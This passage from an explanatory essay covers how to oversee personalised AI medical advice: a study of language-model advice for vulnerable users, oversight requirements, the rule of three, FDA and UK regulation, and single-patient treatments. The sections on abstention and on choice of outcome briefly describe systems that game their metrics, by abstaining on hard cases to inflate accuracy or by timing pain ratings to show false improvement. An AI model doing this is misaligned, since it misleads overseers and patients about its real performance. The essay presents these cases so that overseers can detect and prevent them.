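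The researchers tested whether users would get safer advice if they explained their situation by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. In one version they chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another the facts that regular users of language models said they would be most likely to mention. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. A judge who knew the full profile still scored the answers about one point lower than a judge who didn't.

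The choice of facts made no significant difference, because the two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. So users' ideas about what to mention don't seem to be the main problem, though what people type may differ from what they say they would disclose.

The sizes of these gaps deserve little weight. The judge's instructions allowed it to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than its other rules suggested, and users with strong resources one point higher. This could account for up to half of the two-point drop, and for all of the one-point gap that remained after fuller disclosure. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the judge against human experts. Because nobody followed the advice, the scores reflect the judge's opinion of the risk rather than any measured harm.

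But the problem with judging advice for a generic user is clear even without the exact numbers. Advice to eat less may be fine for most people who want to lose weight but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. An overseer can ask developers to test the same question with users in very different circumstances and to report the results for vulnerable users separately. The test should also allow a conversation, which this study didn't, because a model that asks about medication before it answers could avoid giving dangerous advice.

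### What an overseer can require

An overseer may be a regulator, a hospital or a research ethics committee. None of them can observe individual effects, but they can require a system to operate in a way that makes its failures easier to detect and less harmful.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Record the probability of each possible action | Analysts can't correct for why the system chose what it did |
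| Keep some decisions random | The system stops trying an action and never finds out that it was better |
| Keep a comparison group | People would have improved anyway, and the system gets the credit |
| Limit the available actions | One extreme recommendation injures someone before any statistics can reveal it |
| Abstain when the evidence is weak | The system gives confident advice to people unlike those in its data |
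| Use outcomes that the system can't influence | The system raises its score without helping anyone |
| Set stopping rules in advance | Staff explain away bad results or overreact to bad luck |

The first two work together, as they did in HeartSteps, because recorded probabilities are of little use if the system always picks the action it ranks highest. Randomisation should cover only actions that clinicians consider acceptable for that person.

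A comparison group can be small if many people use the system. Suppose a hospital group treats 20,000 patients a year and randomly assigns 5% of them to usual care. If about 10% of patients have complications, a year's data would measure the system's effect on that rate to within about 1.9 percentage points. The 1,000 patients in usual care aren't giving up a proven benefit as long as nobody knows whether the system helps.

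Limits on a system's actions can be set without estimating the policy's value. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and uses them to examine the AI Clinician. Software can block every action that breaks a limit, while a tired reviewer will miss some. However, a system can stay within every limit and still choose the worse treatment for most patients.

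A system abstains when it makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to a clinician, or suggests an n-of-1 trial if the condition is suitable. Abstention helps only if the system's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Hidden confounding can make a wrong estimate look precise, so the system won't abstain where abstention is most needed. Abstention can also make results look better than they are. If a system picks the better treatment in 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard, it is right about 78% of the time. It can raise its accuracy to 95% by abstaining from every hard case, without improving any of its advice. The overseer should check how often the system abstains and what happens to those patients.

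The choice of outcome matters most for systems that learn. Suppose a pain app decides when to ask for ratings, and users' pain averages 6 in the morning and 4 in the evening. If the app shifts its questions from morning to evening, it will report a 2-point improvement even if users' pain hasn't changed. Fixed rating times would prevent this. Hospital admissions, or an assessment by someone who doesn't know which policy the person followed, are even harder for a system to distort.

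Stopping rules need to account for repeated checks. If an overseer tests the accumulating data for harm ten times at the usual 5% threshold, a harmless system has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. A stricter threshold for each check corrects for this. The rule should also name the policy that takes over, since stopping an insulin program without a replacement could be worse than letting it continue. Technical monitoring like that in Oralytics also helps, but it doesn't detect bad advice.

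### No serious harm in 300 people

Developers often have only a small study to show that a system is safe. Suppose 300 people use it and none of them suffers serious harm. If each person has the same probability p of harm, and one person's harm doesn't affect another's, the chance of seeing no harm in n people is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

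(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 people, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If a million people then used the system, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 serious harms. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 people with no serious harms, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

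The limit doubles to 2% if researchers would have noticed only half of the harms. If only 30 of the 300 people had kidney disease, the rate of harm among people with the disease could be almost 10%. The calculation applies only to the version that those 300 people used, so a major update weakens the evidence.

The rule also doesn't show whether the system caused any harm that later occurs. An overseer who wants to know whether the system doubles the rate of a serious complication needs a comparison group. If that rate is 1% under usual care, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

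### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers get some updates authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The developer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will build and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for an insulin program might allow retraining on new patients' data every three months but not adding another drug.

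This is a sensible answer to the problem that a trial's result covers only one version, but it depends on having good tests for each new version. A developer can check a program that reads X-rays against images with known diagnoses, but there is no equivalent set of correct answers for a treatment policy. If the plan relies on hospital records instead, it takes on all the problems of off-policy evaluation. These get worse over time, because once most doctors follow the system, the newest records will contain few decisions that differ from its advice. Retained randomisation would keep supplying such decisions, so it would be a good condition of any plan that allows a treatment policy to be retrained.

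In practice, few AI medical devices have had to show that they help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute.

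The main reason is legal. Most of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a developer to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. This route doesn't require a new trial, and the existing product may never have had one.

The count of three may be somewhat low, because the researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed others. An earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found randomised trials for six of 691 devices. The figure is also weak evidence about tailored treatment, because radiology accounts for 78% of the devices and only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment decisions. Accuracy may be reasonable evidence of benefit for a program that finds fractures, because doctors already know how to treat them. It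 isn't enough for a program that chooses the treatment, unless the program's choices match what earlier trials support.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing a device before authorisation, first on varied past data and then in a study of at least 500 people in ordinary care. After authorisation, they propose a trial of at least 2,000 people that measures outcomes that matter to patients. They also want developers to track versions strictly and to revalidate a device when its performance or patient population changes. These sample sizes would suit common conditions, but a system for rare diseases might never reach 2,000 patients unless the trial combined many diseases.

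Regulators are still deciding what to do about generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that, under the FDA paper's approach, risk would depend partly on how independently a system acts, from giving general information to acting entirely on its own. The other factor, according to the law firm Katten, is the clinical significance of what the system does.

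Human review matters to the first factor because a supervised system counts as less independent. The experiments on reviewers suggest that regulators should treat it this way only if the developer shows that reviewers catch the system's typical errors, not only absurd ones. The paper does recognise that some users are poor reviewers. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that systems for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

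The FDA also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. Developers would first test a system on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. This is reasonable for a system that applies established medical knowledge. But the evidence that a doctor's treatments work comes from trials, not from the doctor's licence, and a system that invents its own dosing rule has no such trials behind it. The assessment would also have to include patients in varied circumstances, or it would repeat the mistake of judging advice for a generic user.

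None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and plans to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Separately, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

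Britain is moving towards supervising products throughout their lives. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reports that in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is already trying this in AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI devices under its supervision. British and American officials discussed their plans at a conference in Boston that month, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Continuous supervision suits systems that keep changing, but even years of monitoring can't show that a system helps if there is nothing to compare it with.

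### Medicines made for one patient

Regulators have already allowed some treatments that no population trial could test. In 2018, doctors in Boston gave a girl named Mila Makovec milasen, a drug they had designed for her alone. She had Batten disease, a fatal brain disease, and an extra piece of DNA in one of her genes made her cells misread it. Milasen is a short synthetic strand that blocks this misreading. Before treating her, the researchers showed that it corrected the error in her cells in the laboratory, and they tested its safety in rats. After treatment, she had fewer and shorter seizures, but the disease continued and she died in 2021.

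In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby named KJ Muldoon a gene-editing treatment that they and their colleagues had built for his mutation in about six months. His liver could not process ammonia properly, which can damage the brain. After treatment he could eat more protein and needed less medication. The doctors relied on these changes as evidence that the edit had worked, because taking a liver sample to confirm it was too risky for him.

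Later that year, the FDA's leaders described a "plausible mechanism" approach to such treatments. A developer has to identify the specific biological fault that causes the disease, aim the treatment at it, and know how the disease usually progresses without treatment. They should also confirm, where possible, that the treatment reached its target, and show that the patient improved. If several patients in a row do well with treatments made by the same method, the FDA can consider approving the method for others. This resembles testing a policy, because the evidence is about the method of producing treatments rather than any single treatment.

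Tailored AI advice usually lacks most of this evidence, though how much varies with the condition. We can compare a gene therapy with an insulin program and with the exercise advice that Maya received for her back pain:

| Evidence | Gene therapy for one child | Insulin program | Exercise advice for back pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cause | A specific mutation | Too little insulin, or a weak response to it | Often unclear |
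| Test before use | The patient's cells, or animals with the mutation | Simulated patients | No close equivalent |
| Course without treatment | Often severe and predictable | High blood sugar continues | Varies, and many people recover |
| Sign that treatment reached its target | Sometimes a laboratory test | Blood sugar within hours | None |

The predictable course serves much of the purpose of a control group. If a disease always gets worse, a clear and lasting improvement in one child is strong evidence, while Maya's recovery is weak evidence. Even in genetic diseases, this reasoning works best for large effects. Mila's seizures varied from day to day, so her case is stronger evidence that the drug corrected the error in her cells than that it changed the course of her disease.

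A language model can write a plausible mechanism for almost any recommendation, so an explanation alone shouldn't count as this kind of evidence. For milasen, the explanation led to a prediction about the patient's cells that laboratory tests could have disproved. An overseer could likewise require an AI system to predict a measurable change before treatment starts. The insulin program can do this easily, and the exercise program probably can't. However, Maya can stop and restart her exercises, while KJ's doctors can't undo his edit. When advice is easy to reverse, a randomised comparison is usually possible, so developers have less reason to rely on mechanism instead.
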